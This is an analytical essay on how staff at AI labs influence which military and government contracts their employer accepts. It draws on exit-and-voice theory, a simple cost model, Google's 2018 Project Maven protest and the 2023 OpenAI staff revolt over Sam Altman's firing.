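# How employees limit what a safety-focused AI lab can agree to

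## How employees can limit what an AI lab agrees to

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop the most capable AI models. They sell access to these models to consumers, businesses and, increasingly, governments, including armed forces and intelligence agencies. Executives sign the contracts, but they depend on a fairly small number of researchers and engineers who can quit, refuse the work or complain in public. Because losing or angering these employees would harm the lab, they have some say over which contracts it takes and on what terms. This influence is called staff leverage.

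The subject matters most at a safety-focused lab, an AI developer that presents itself to recruits and the public as working to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic is the clearest example. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that President Trump then said he had directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and that the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This designation means the government has found that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from defense contracts and from contractors' defense work. Any role Anthropic's employees played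 in the refusal is much harder to establish than the refusal itself.

### The people a lab depends on

Workforce composition here means how scarce employees' skills are, why they joined the lab, what citizenship and clearances they hold, and how the lab pays them.

Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, argues that top AI researchers are scarce. An AI technologist had once told the author that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The author wrote that the number had since grown, but that very few people could push the frontier further, and that standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more. The figure of 100 is weakly supported, since it is one technologist's guess. The pay is better evidence of scarcity, because companies do not pay that much for people they could easily replace.

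A departure also harms a lab beyond the expense of hiring a replacement. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes interrupted projects, unsettled colleagues and companies that repeatedly pay to recruit or keep the same small group of people.

Much of the pay comes as stock, which can make it harder or easier to quit. Shares usually vest, meaning they become the employee's to keep, over several years, so someone who quits early gives up money. But Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Meta had offered AI researchers large stock packages with accelerated vesting, which let some of them turn shares into cash within months, and that public offerings at OpenAI and Anthropic would bring staff there large payouts. A researcher who has cashed out can afford to resign on principle. Until then, the researcher has a financial interest in any contract or dispute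 with the government that affects the company's value.

Citizenship matters because many researchers are not US citizens, and some of them work on visas that depend on their employer. Few lab employees of any nationality hold a security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information and is normally given only to US citizens.

### Willingness and eligibility

Staff can limit what a lab agrees to because they are unwilling to do the work, and would object to it or leave over it, or because they are ineligible, meaning the law does not allow them to do the work or see it. An engineer who declines to help build a targeting system is unavailable for the project, as is one who lacks the required clearance, but only the first chose not to work on it.

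Managers can address unwillingness with better contract terms, reassurance, money or a transfer to another team, but they cannot make an employee eligible through persuasion. The government grants clearances and decides which technology a company may share with foreign staff, because US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export (a "deemed export"). When an export order cut foreign staff off from Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against it, Fortune (2026) reported. A government can therefore put pressure on a lab by tightening eligibility, but employees still decide what work they are willing to do.

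The two limits compound. Suppose a classified contract needs 20 engineers with clearances and the lab employs 25. If six of them refuse to work on it, the lab can't staff the contract, even if it has thousands of other employees.

### Exit and voice

The standard terms for discontent inside organizations come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members who think their organization is getting worse can leave (exit) or object from inside and try to change it (voice). When members leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. Voice takes more effort, but it gives managers the reasons for the discontent. Loyalty, meaning attachment to the organization, makes members slower to leave and can make them more willing to speak up.

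When people can easily leave an organization, its members tend to put less pressure on it to change. In Hirschman's example, the parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children from a declining public school to private ones, so the school loses the people who could have explained what was going wrong. Similarly, if the employees most troubled by military work resign from a lab over one contract, the next contract could meet less resistance. But departures can also prompt protest. Hirschman later acknowledged that mass emigration from East Germany in 1989 drove people who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change. Employees with other job offers can also press their complaints more forcefully because they can credibly threaten to quit.

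Hirschman wrote in a later essay that he had originally treated exit as generally requiring no sacrifice except where loyalty was present, and voice as taking time, effort and perhaps money. He reconsidered his view of voice after the wave of protest that followed the US invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings in 1970. His assumption about exit is also doubtful for lab employees, who can lose unvested stock and, for some, a visa if they leave.

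Employees can object in several ways short of resigning. The mildest is to raise a concern internally, by asking a question at a staff meeting, writing a memo or talking to a manager. This takes little effort, but managers can quietly ignore it. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of people who work in software, 25% of respondents did not feel empowered to intervene when they noticed ethical issues in their employer's products, and 19% were unsure whether more senior colleagues would consider their concerns. Earlier research that the survey draws on followed people whose concerns managers had dismissed. Some recast the concern as a financial or reputational risk to the company. Others put in less effort, which scholars of employment call neglect, a response missing from Hirschman's original pair of exit and voice. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025)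 cites research showing that engineers hold back for reasons that include money worries, immigration status and feeling unsafe at work. Star AI researchers presumably have less to fear than the average software engineer, but many of a lab's employees are not star researchers.

A petition shows managers how many employees object, and shows those employees that they aren't alone. Google employees used one in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that applied AI to drone footage. Employees risk little by signing, so a signature is weak evidence that they would leave. Refusing a task is riskier, but it hurts the lab only if nobody else can or will do the task.

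Resignation is a form of exit, and employees who resign publicly also use voice. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two examples from the same week of February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a farewell letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The letter did not specify a reason for leaving, so it was hard for managers to answer or act on. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI with an essay in *The New York Times* that criticized a specific policy, the company's advertising strategy.

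A whistleblower is an employee who reports wrongdoing or danger to a regulator, the public or an internal channel. Brookings notes that lab employees have already asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, to investigate their own company. Whistleblowing works best when someone has broken a rule, because a regulator can do little about a lawful contract that staff merely dislike.

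Union action is the least developed form of employee influence at AI labs. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) draws on interviews with 44 US tech workers who organize their colleagues, and describes a movement whose members want control over what they produce as well as their working conditions. US labor law requires employers to bargain with a union over pay, hours and conditions, but mostly leaves the choice of customers to management. A union at a lab would therefore have no automatic right to bargain over a defense contract.

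Anthropic also plans to give employees a vote. In September 2026, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) carried a report that employees would receive a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate issues. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, this Class E stock will go to employees other than the co-founders, carry no economic rights and give them a vote "only on certain limited matters". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the independent body that elects a majority of the board. That could matter a good deal in a fight over who runs the company, but stockholders do not ordinarily vote on customer contracts, so it gives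 staff no direct way to block one.

### When staff can deter a deal

The political scientist Scott Gehlbach turned Hirschman's scheme into a formal model. In the model, exit causes a loss that leaders can prevent by choosing a different policy. Preventing exit leaves a surplus, and members get part of it if they have developed a voice, which takes resources. Leaders may prefer to suppress voice and keep the whole surplus.

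The model is general, but the same reasoning gives a rough condition for a single contract at an AI lab. Staff deter the deal when

*N* × *C* + *D* + *R* > *V* + *P*

where *N* is the expected number of leavers, *C* the average cost of replacing one, *D* the cost of delay to the lab's other work, *R* the cost of recruits who no longer want to come, *V* the value of the deal to the lab and *P* the cost of refusing it. All of these are forecasts that managers make before they sign. Staff who seem ready to leave can therefore win without anybody leaving, and staff who hear about a contract only after the signing have lost most of their chance.

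In an example with invented numbers, a government agency offers a lab a contract worth $200 million in profit. Four hundred employees sign a letter against it, and managers guess that one in ten of them would quit, so *N* is 40. Replacing each would cost $4 million, or $160 million in all. Managers also expect $60 million of damage from delays and $30 million from lost recruits, which brings the left side to $250 million. If refusing costs nothing, the right side is $200 million, so the lab turns the contract down.

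Now suppose the agency adds a penalty for refusing, the loss of $500 million of other business. The right side rises to $700 million and the lab signs, even though no employee has changed their mind. To deter the deal, 153 people would now have to be ready to leave, which is 38% of the signers instead of 10%. Even an unlikely penalty can change the decision. If managers see a one-in-ten chance that the agency will carry it out, the two sides are equal at $250 million, and any higher chance favors signing.

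Refusing and signing are rarely the only options. Suppose the lab could write limits into the contract that cut its value to $150 million but leave only five people angry enough to quit, with no delays and no lost recruits. The net results for the lab, in millions of invented dollars, are then:

| The lab's choice | No penalty for refusing | Penalty of 500 for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Sign as offered | −50 | −50 |
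| Refuse | 0 | −500 |
| Sign with limits, if the agency accepts them | +130 | +130 |

The contract with limits is the best option in both columns. This is an example of Gehlbach's surplus, and it suggests that staff leverage will change a clause more often than it cancels a deal. If the agency rejects the limits, the lab's choice depends on the penalty. The lab walks away if there is no penalty, but if there is one, it signs the contract as offered and loses the staff who resign.

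Real penalties can be large and hard to put a limit on. Fortune reported that by mid-June 2026 the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned in a filing that the dispute could do the company "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and could lead customers to delay or drop purchases. Those customers need not have any connection to the military.

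The condition is crude in at least two ways. It treats departures as independent, but one respected person's resignation can lead a whole team to leave, and losing ten people from the group that trains the models is different from losing ten people scattered across offices. It also counts only money, but leaders who think a use of their models is wrong may refuse it even if that loses money and staff haven't pressured them.

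### What hiring on a mission does

A lab that recruits on a mission attracts people who believe in it and will judge the lab by it. The State of AI, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* interview, describes an employee named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and resigned the same year. Coxon called the work there sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. This is one secondhand anecdote, but it fits the mechanism. In the leverage condition, a mission raises both *N* and *R*, because a contract that looks like a broken promise drives away current staff and future applicants who would have accepted the same contract at another lab.

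The leaders of a safety-focused lab often share their employees' views. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, and the company's prospectus states that concern about existential risk exists "within our organization", Nolan writes. When the lab refuses a contract that executives and staff dislike for the same reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether staff would have stopped it if executives had wanted to sign. Cases where the two groups disagree are more informative, whether executives dropped a deal they wanted after staff objected or signed it anyway.

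Employees can join a lab because they care about safety and also believe that arming democracies serves it. Anthropic warns in its filing that authoritarian governments could use AI to build surveillance states, and commits to working with free societies against that. Other employees may dislike a contract but stay because they think the lab would be worse without them, which keeps *N* low however strongly they feel.

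Employees also continue to self-select after the lab signs a contract. Those who leave are mostly people who objected to it, and the next year's applicants know what the lab sells. Within a few years, the workforce may consist largely of people who accept the contract.

### The case that managers decide anyway

Skeptics about staff leverage first point out that training a single model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and that executives control those budgets. A Brookings piece that calls lab staff perhaps the most powerful workforce in modern history also concedes that there may be no employee who can stop a release alone. It adds that when people resign because they could not change their company's direction, others take their places, "often with similar ideas".

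Anthropic's planned share structure gives employees no formal role in casting the controlling vote. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a single share, owned by the seven co-founders' holding company, will carry 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. If most of the founders cannot agree how to vote it, its votes will be split in the same proportion as those of public shareholders.

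A lab can also find other people willing to take the jobs. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of how computer science students in Canada and the United States look for work, found that about a fifth of respondents indicated that the prestige and salary of big technology companies outweighed their ethical concerns. Such graduates can fill junior posts, but they are much less able to replace someone who knows why the last training run failed, because they would need years to gain that knowledge.

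An objection that is harder to answer is that leverage depends on which employees object. One commenter on the forum post *AI safety has 12 months left* argued that safety researchers never had any leverage, and that the balance would shift only when AI automates the star capabilities researchers, who make the models more powerful. A forum comment proves nothing, but the leverage condition has the same implication, because *C* varies enormously from one employee to the next. If the objectors are mostly in teams that managers believe they could ship a model without, even a long list of names carries little leverage. *C* also falls for everyone as AI takes over more of a lab's work.

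Still, the amount labs pay to keep employees suggests that they can't replace them as easily as skeptics claim. The skeptics are probably right about most individual resignations, but their argument is weaker when the people who build the models credibly threaten to leave together. OpenAI's staff used such a threat in 2023 to bring back a chief executive whom the board had fired. But that dispute was about who would run the company, and many people who would fight for a popular boss would not give up their stock over a clause in a defense contract.

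### Questions to put to each case

Employees' leverage is hard to observe. Managers have little reason to admit that they gave in to staff, and a deal they never pursued because they feared how staff would react leaves no record. Five questions help in judging a particular dispute.

- What did staff ask for? Canceling a contract, adding limits to it and gaining a say over future contracts cost a lab very different amounts.
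- What share of the staff joined? A thousand signatures are half of a lab of 2,000 and under one percent of a company of Google's size. It also matters which teams the signers came from.
- What could they threaten? Staff with scarce skills and offers from rivals can credibly leave. Others may have only embarrassment to offer, or a refusal that a colleague can cover.
- What changed? The wording of a contract or a policy is better evidence than an executive's expression of concern, and the change counts for staff only if leaders would not have made it anyway.
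- Did it last? A lab can rewrite a policy after the objectors have gone, and a rival can take the contract that the lab turned down.

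## Google and Project Maven, 2018

In June 2018, after three months of employee protest, Google announced that it would let its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, expire. Journalists and at least one retired general still compare later disputes over military AI with this one, often describing it as a win for staff. The employees got Google out of the program, but they got less than they had asked for, and the program grew without the company.

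### What Google was building

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones filmed far more than its analysts could watch. Bob Work, who launched the program as deputy defense secretary, said that analysts viewed and catalogued about 15% of the footage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official*. Maven was supposed to help with computer vision, software that picks out and labels objects in an image. Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* broke the news of Google's involvement. It reported that the software's initial goal was to detect objects in as many as 38 categories, and that Maven let the military track individuals as they came and went from different places. Analysts would then check the images the software flagged.

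A Google spokesperson said the company was providing open-source software for use on unclassified data, and for "non-offensive uses only". Google's engineers were more involved than that suggests. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), drawing on an internal timeline of the project, reported that a team from Google Cloud, the division that rents out computing power, visited an Air Force base in October 2017 to meet the analysts who would use the software, and that engineers kept working with the military to improve it.

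Calling the work "non-offensive" was also an exaggeration. The software did not fire weapons, but The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked bidders to help analysts interpret drone images so that it could better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State.

### How staff found out and what they did

Google won the Maven contract in September 2017 and kept it quiet. It worked through a Virginia company called ECS Federal, under terms that ruled out press releases without mutual consent. In the leaked emails, Fei-Fei Li, then head scientist at Google Cloud, called the deal "red meat to the media". Aileen Black, who worked in defense sales, predicted that the news would get out and asked whether Google shouldn't release it on its own terms. Google did not do so, and in late February 2018 information about the project appeared on an internal mailing list. Within about a week it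 was in the press.

Employees responded with an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (printed in IT-Online, 2018). They asked him to cancel Maven immediately, and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had already assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that the military could easily use it to help with those tasks once Google delivered it. They also warned that the contract would irreparably damage Google's "ability to compete for talent".

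Shane and Wakabayashi (2018) reported in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the protest letter by April 4. By mid-May, nearly 4,000 had signed. Newser's *3K Google Workers Sign Letter to CEO Over Pentagon Work* (2018) put the 3,100 at "not quite 5%" of the workforce, which implies a little over 62,000 employees, about 6% of whom had signed by mid-May.

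Managers first tried to reassure employees. According to Fortune (2018), Greene said at a staff meeting in April that Google was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven until it had them. She also said she was sorry that the company had signed the contract without them. She and other employees hosted debates with speakers for and against the project.

Google still had not published the principles in mid-May, when Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning in protest. Gizmodo called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision, though they involved fewer than one employee in 5,000. Some of those leaving objected to using software in potentially lethal work, or to any military work at all. Others complained that executives had become less open and no longer listened. "The strongest possible statement I could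 take against this was to leave," one of them told Gizmodo. Many also voiced their objections as they left, in written accounts that colleagues gathered in an internal document.

More than 1,000 academics also put pressure on Google by signing their own petition, according to *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018).

On June 1, Greene told staff at the cloud division's weekly meeting that Google would work on Maven until the contract ended in March 2019 and would not renew it. She said the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue the project today, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018).

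### How much money was at stake

Greene had told employees that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. The emails, which The Intercept published the day before her announcement, contain much larger numbers.

| Amount | What it measured |
|---|---|
| $9 million | The contract, as Greene described it to staff |
| $15 million over 18 months | Google's share, in Black's email of September 2017 |
| $25 million to $30 million | The whole deal, including the share of other companies |
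| $250 million a year | The level Black expected as the program grew |
| $10 billion over 10 years | JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract that Google also hoped to win |

The Intercept read the $250 million as revenue Google expected to receive. Black's words were "expect spend is budgeted at 250 M per year", which could also mean the Pentagon's total spending on the program. Either way, Google's sales staff saw Maven as a way into a much larger business. Black linked Maven directly to the Pentagon's plans to move its computing to the cloud, and called the fast-tracked security certification that came with the work "priceless".

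Under the leverage condition, the more Maven was worth to Google, the larger the loss staff had to threaten. If it was worth $15 million, then even if all of that was profit, a dozen resignations would have cancelled it out at a cost of $1.25 million each. If it was worth $250 million a year, each resignation would have had to cost nearly $21 million to cancel out a single year, far more than it costs to replace an ordinary software engineer. So if executives believed the larger figure, the dozen resignations cannot explain the decision, but fear of further resignations, lost recruits and a worse public reputation could. Greene's remark about the backlash fits this explanation, but it doesn't distinguish the protest inside Google from the bad press outside.

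### Why the protest worked

The money Google was certain to lose was tiny compared with the more than $100 billion a year that its parent, Alphabet, took in. The hundreds of millions were a forecast. Executives could give up Maven without missing a financial target and still hope to win other military work later.

Google's employees also had little reason to fear for their jobs. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said in an interview for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Beatrice Nolan, 2026) that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry have since weakened tech workers' influence. In 2018 Google needed its employees' goodwill to hire people as well as to keep them. One employee who resigned told Gizmodo that they could no longer in good faith recommend that anyone join the company. When engineers feel that way, a company that relies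 on them to attract other engineers can find it harder to hire, even if they stay.

Google had also long encouraged its employees to challenge product decisions, and in 2015 employees and users made it reverse a ban on sexually explicit posts on Blogger, its blogging service. The company had built the tools that employees used to organize against Maven. They learned about the project on a company mailing list and circulated the petition internally. According to Laura Nolan, managers later responded by shutting down many of the mailing lists and the internal social network. The employees' success in 2018 may therefore have made later campaigns at Google harder to win.

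Press coverage made waiting more damaging. *Clash of cultures?*, a column in the defense trade publication C4ISRNET, argued that Google was dropping Maven partly because its employees "owned the message". This was easy for them because Google and the Pentagon had agreed to say nothing, so the public first heard of the program from people who were upset about it.

Finally, nobody in the government threatened Google, and no official tried to bar it from federal business as the administration did with Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, since Amazon and several other large companies had competed for the same work. However, Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI around the same time, reportedly over ethical concerns about the Pentagon's use of AI, according to FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven was a ‘little bit of a canary’*. If so, the protest contributed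 to Google giving up a chance at $10 billion. It is unclear how likely Google was to win. Gizmodo described it as one of the lead contenders, but Conger and Cameron had noted that Amazon and Microsoft offered cloud products for data classified as secret and Google did not.

All of these conditions held at once, so the case can't show which of them the employees could have done without.

### What the employees got

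The employees did not get the cancellation they asked for. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) wrote that she wanted to be "unequivocal that Google Cloud honors its contracts". Google worked on Maven for nine more months and promised only that it would not seek follow-on contracts.

The employees got part of the policy they wanted. On June 7, Google published AI Principles that ruled out four kinds of application: technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technology whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. This was much narrower than a promise never to build warfare technology. Google said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and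 rescue.

These principles might not have ruled out Maven. Google had maintained that the software only flagged images for people to review, so its principal purpose was not to injure anyone. The US government was unlikely to concede that its drone surveillance violated international norms. Google also still judged its own compliance. Castelino said at the time that it was unclear whether the principles could hold the company to account or keep it out of similar programs.

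Google might have written its AI principles without the protest, but the protest probably decided when they appeared and how firm they were on weapons. Greene wrote that the company had seen the need for such principles when it first considered the Maven contract. But it signed without them and had still published none eight months later, when nearly 4,000 employees were asking for a policy. Greene also wrote that Google had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the text, so the employees who were hardest to replace had a say in it. The protest's effect on the Maven contract is clearer, because Google's own sales staff had expected that work to grow.

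### What happened to the work

As the contract ran out in March 2019, The Intercept (2019) obtained an email from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs. Walker wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and use Google's ordinary cloud computing service for some of it. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved this arrangement, under which Google stopped supplying the AI but continued renting out computers for part of the project.

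The Pentagon's plans had always gone beyond labeling footage. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, described them in an interview, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). Maven's chief, Marine colonel Drew Cukor, wanted a digital map of the battlefield on which an officer could click a white dot, get its coordinates and target it. Manson calls this "a kind of Google Earth for war" and says Google was meant to build it. When Google didn't renew its contract, Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data analysis company that already worked with the military.

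The result was Maven Smart System, which combines drone video, intercepted signals and other data from about 179 feeds, by a recent public count. Every US combatant command now has it. American forces in Europe used it to find Russian military equipment and pass the locations to Ukraine. In 2026 the military used it in the war against Iran, where US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. From July 2025 the system also included Anthropic's model, Claude. With language models, the military could process five times as many targets a day, according to GZERO Media's *The Anthropic-Pentagon fallout, explained* (2026).

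The petitioners were right about where the technology was heading, and their protest may have slowed it but did not stop it. The analyst Peter Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, calls the damage from Google's withdrawal "real and lasting". But the Pentagon put another $100 million into Maven a month after the news broke, and VentureBeat (2018) reported plans to expand the program in the same week Google pulled out.

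Many signers had the narrower aim of keeping their own work out of targeting. Google's pledge on weapons served that aim for more than six years. The company removed the pledge in February 2025, and Senator Markey's office (2025) protested the removal in a letter to Pichai. In 2026, Google agreed to let the military use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### The Pentagon's side

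Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran Maven, was fairly relaxed about losing Google. In 2019 he called the episode "a little bit of a canary in a coal mine", FedScoop reported. If a supplier was going to back out, he preferred that it do so then rather than on the verge of a conflict, when the military would be asking for help. He blamed a lack of transparency on both sides for letting what he called wild stories spread. He said Maven was not a weapons project. That was true of the software Google delivered, but it is hard to reconcile with the targeting map that Cukor had in mind.

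Shanahan also said that the Maven team had been very pleased with Google's products and had strong support from its senior leaders and the people on the project. Some of the engineers, he said, had felt almost ostracized by colleagues who criticized them for working with the military. Google's staff did not all agree about the work, and the protest was hard on those who had chosen to do it. Walker, who was on stage with him, described Google's exit as a decision about one "discrete contract".

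Work was angrier. He said that the Pentagon had deliberately picked "the absolute least objectionable thing" for its first AI project. He answered the employees' worry that the data might one day contribute to someone's death by saying that it might also save 500 people. He accused them of creating "an enormous moral hazard" for themselves. Economists use that term for taking risks whose consequences fall on other people, and Work seems to have meant something similar, that Google's engineers would not be the ones to suffer if soldiers or civilians died because nobody had watched the video. He also asked why they had not complained about Google's AI research in China. OODA Loop reported him as saying that the Chinese state's policy of fusing civilian and military research would connect any such work to the armed forces.

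Work's complaint about China has some merit as a charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that the employees were wrong about drones. His complaint that they had never talked to the Defense Department is weaker. According to Black's email, the department had agreed to say nothing about Google without the company's approval, and most employees did not know about the contract until five months after Google signed it.

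These complaints reflect a broader argument that voters choose the government that commands the military, but nobody elected Google's engineers, and the 6% who signed the petition did not speak for most of their colleagues. If a supplier's staff can veto military projects, a small, unaccountable group gains power over national defense. In 2026, officials and executives made a version of this argument about companies. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions, according to O'Brien (2026), in *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic*. jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* (2026) attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the similar view that an elected government, not a private company, should define ethical use.

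Maven is a poor example of the danger, however. Google fulfilled its contract, the Pentagon had a replacement when it ended, and no military operation is known to have suffered. Suppliers in a democracy are ordinarily free to decline another sale, just as employees are free to quit. If a government thinks a product is too important for that, it can ask the legislature for the power to compel its sale, and then has to defend the decision in public. The argument that there is a danger is much stronger when a military at war already depends on one company's technology and would need months to replace it. Shanahan was glad to have avoided that situation.

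In February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over the limits it wanted on the use of Claude, Shanahan wrote that he was sympathetic to Anthropic's position, "more so than I was to Google's in 2018", though people could reasonably expect him to side with the Pentagon. He called Anthropic's red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons reasonable. He also gave a technical reason, that no current language model belonged in a fully autonomous lethal weapon, in comments Gary Marcus reprinted in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*. Anthropic's request was also much narrower than that of Google's petitioners, who had wanted their company out of "the business of war" altogether. Anthropic was already working on classified networks and asked to keep two limits on what the military did with its model.

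## OpenAI's staff and the removal of Sam Altman, 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board, whose job was to put the organization's mission above profit, fired chief executive Sam Altman. In response, 97% of employees signed a letter telling the board to resign and bring him back. By comparison, about 6% of Google's employees signed the petition against Project Maven. OpenAI's employees got nearly everything they asked for within two days.

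### The five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses human abilities) benefits all humanity. It added a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money, chiefly from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Most of the directors were independent and held no equity in OpenAI.

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that Altman was leaving because, it said, he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the independent directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo had voted to remove him. The four also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from the board. Brockman quit within hours, as did the head of research and a handful of other researchers, according to GeekWire.

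The board named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, and by Sunday it had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that his company was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team.

The staff letter came out on Monday. Its signatories wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, according to the text printed in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. They would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and it reinstated Altman and Brockman. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed, though he had voted for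 the firing four days earlier.

Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return. Toner and McCauley left the board, and Bret Taylor, whom the letter had suggested, joined it along with the economist Larry Summers. The staff had wanted the whole board to resign, but D'Angelo stayed.

### The board's reasons and the staff's complaint

Much of the evidence about those days comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now competes with it, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The court ruled against Musk after a trial in Oakland in spring 2026, KQED reported. Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claims, so they are a partial record. But the text messages were written during the crisis, which makes them harder to discount than what people said about it years later.

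McCauley testified that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. In deposition excerpts in Heath's *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, she agreed with a lawyer's list of six incidents that had contributed to the firing. Four involved safety. Altman had been slow to add an AI safety expert to the board. He had told directors that an internal safety board had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model. He had failed to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that went ahead without safety review. He had also misreported legal advice about whether a later version needed such a review. The other two incidents were releasing ChatGPT without telling the board and giving a false account of what McCauley had said about Toner.

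OpenAI's employees heard almost none of this at the time. PYMNTS reported that the signatories complained that the board had given no evidence for its allegations. Shear, whom the directors had just appointed, said that the way they removed Altman had "seriously damaged our trust". Senior executives could not get an explanation either. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, they gave the board 30 minutes to explain itself or resign, and threatened to quit if it did neither.

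The signatories also presented themselves as defending the mission. They wrote that the board had undermined it, lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and had acted against the company's interests by replacing Murati after two days. Their most serious charge was that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever later testified that Toner had said something to that effect when executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman.

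Toner's remark is a defensible reading of the directors' duties. They were responsible for the mission, and a board that can never accept the loss of the company has little power over its chief executive. But employees had good reason to expect an explanation before the board put their jobs and years of work at risk, and "not consistently candid" was not an explanation. The board might have lost even if it had explained the safety incidents, but by saying so little it gave staff who cared about safety no reason to take its side.

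Murati could have told employees more. According to Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, she had given Sutskever much of the material for a 52-page memo about Altman that he sent to the independent directors. She was then the first to sign the letter. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested in telling her team" how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. In her deposition, Murati stood by her criticisms and said they were entirely about management. McCauley also testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Those reports are secondhand, but many people clearly signed without knowing what the board knew, or that Murati was one of its main sources.

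### How Microsoft made the threat credible

Microsoft's offer removed most of what employees usually lose by quitting. The staff wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for all of them, under the same bosses. Microsoft also already had a license to OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers it ran on, so employees could expect to keep doing much the same work.

By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., ready to file on Monday morning. Nadella later confirmed that the company had estimated the cost of absorbing OpenAI's team at about $25 billion, enough to match employees' pay and unvested equity, GeekWire reported. That averages more than $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though some held far more equity than others. Sutskever's vested shares were worth $4 billion, according to Heath,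 and counting them would have raised the total to $29 billion.

Nadella wanted to keep these people from joining competitors, who were already recruiting. Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, promised to match the full pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned and made a separate offer to employees on US visas. Foreign employees who might otherwise have had to keep quiet or leave the country now had job offers from at least two large companies.

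At first the letter seemed unlikely to move the directors. According to Field, when Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it, she replied that it "wouldn't matter" and that the directors "don't care if everyone quits". The independent directors had no shares to lose, so a threat to the company's value did not sway them as it would ordinary managers.

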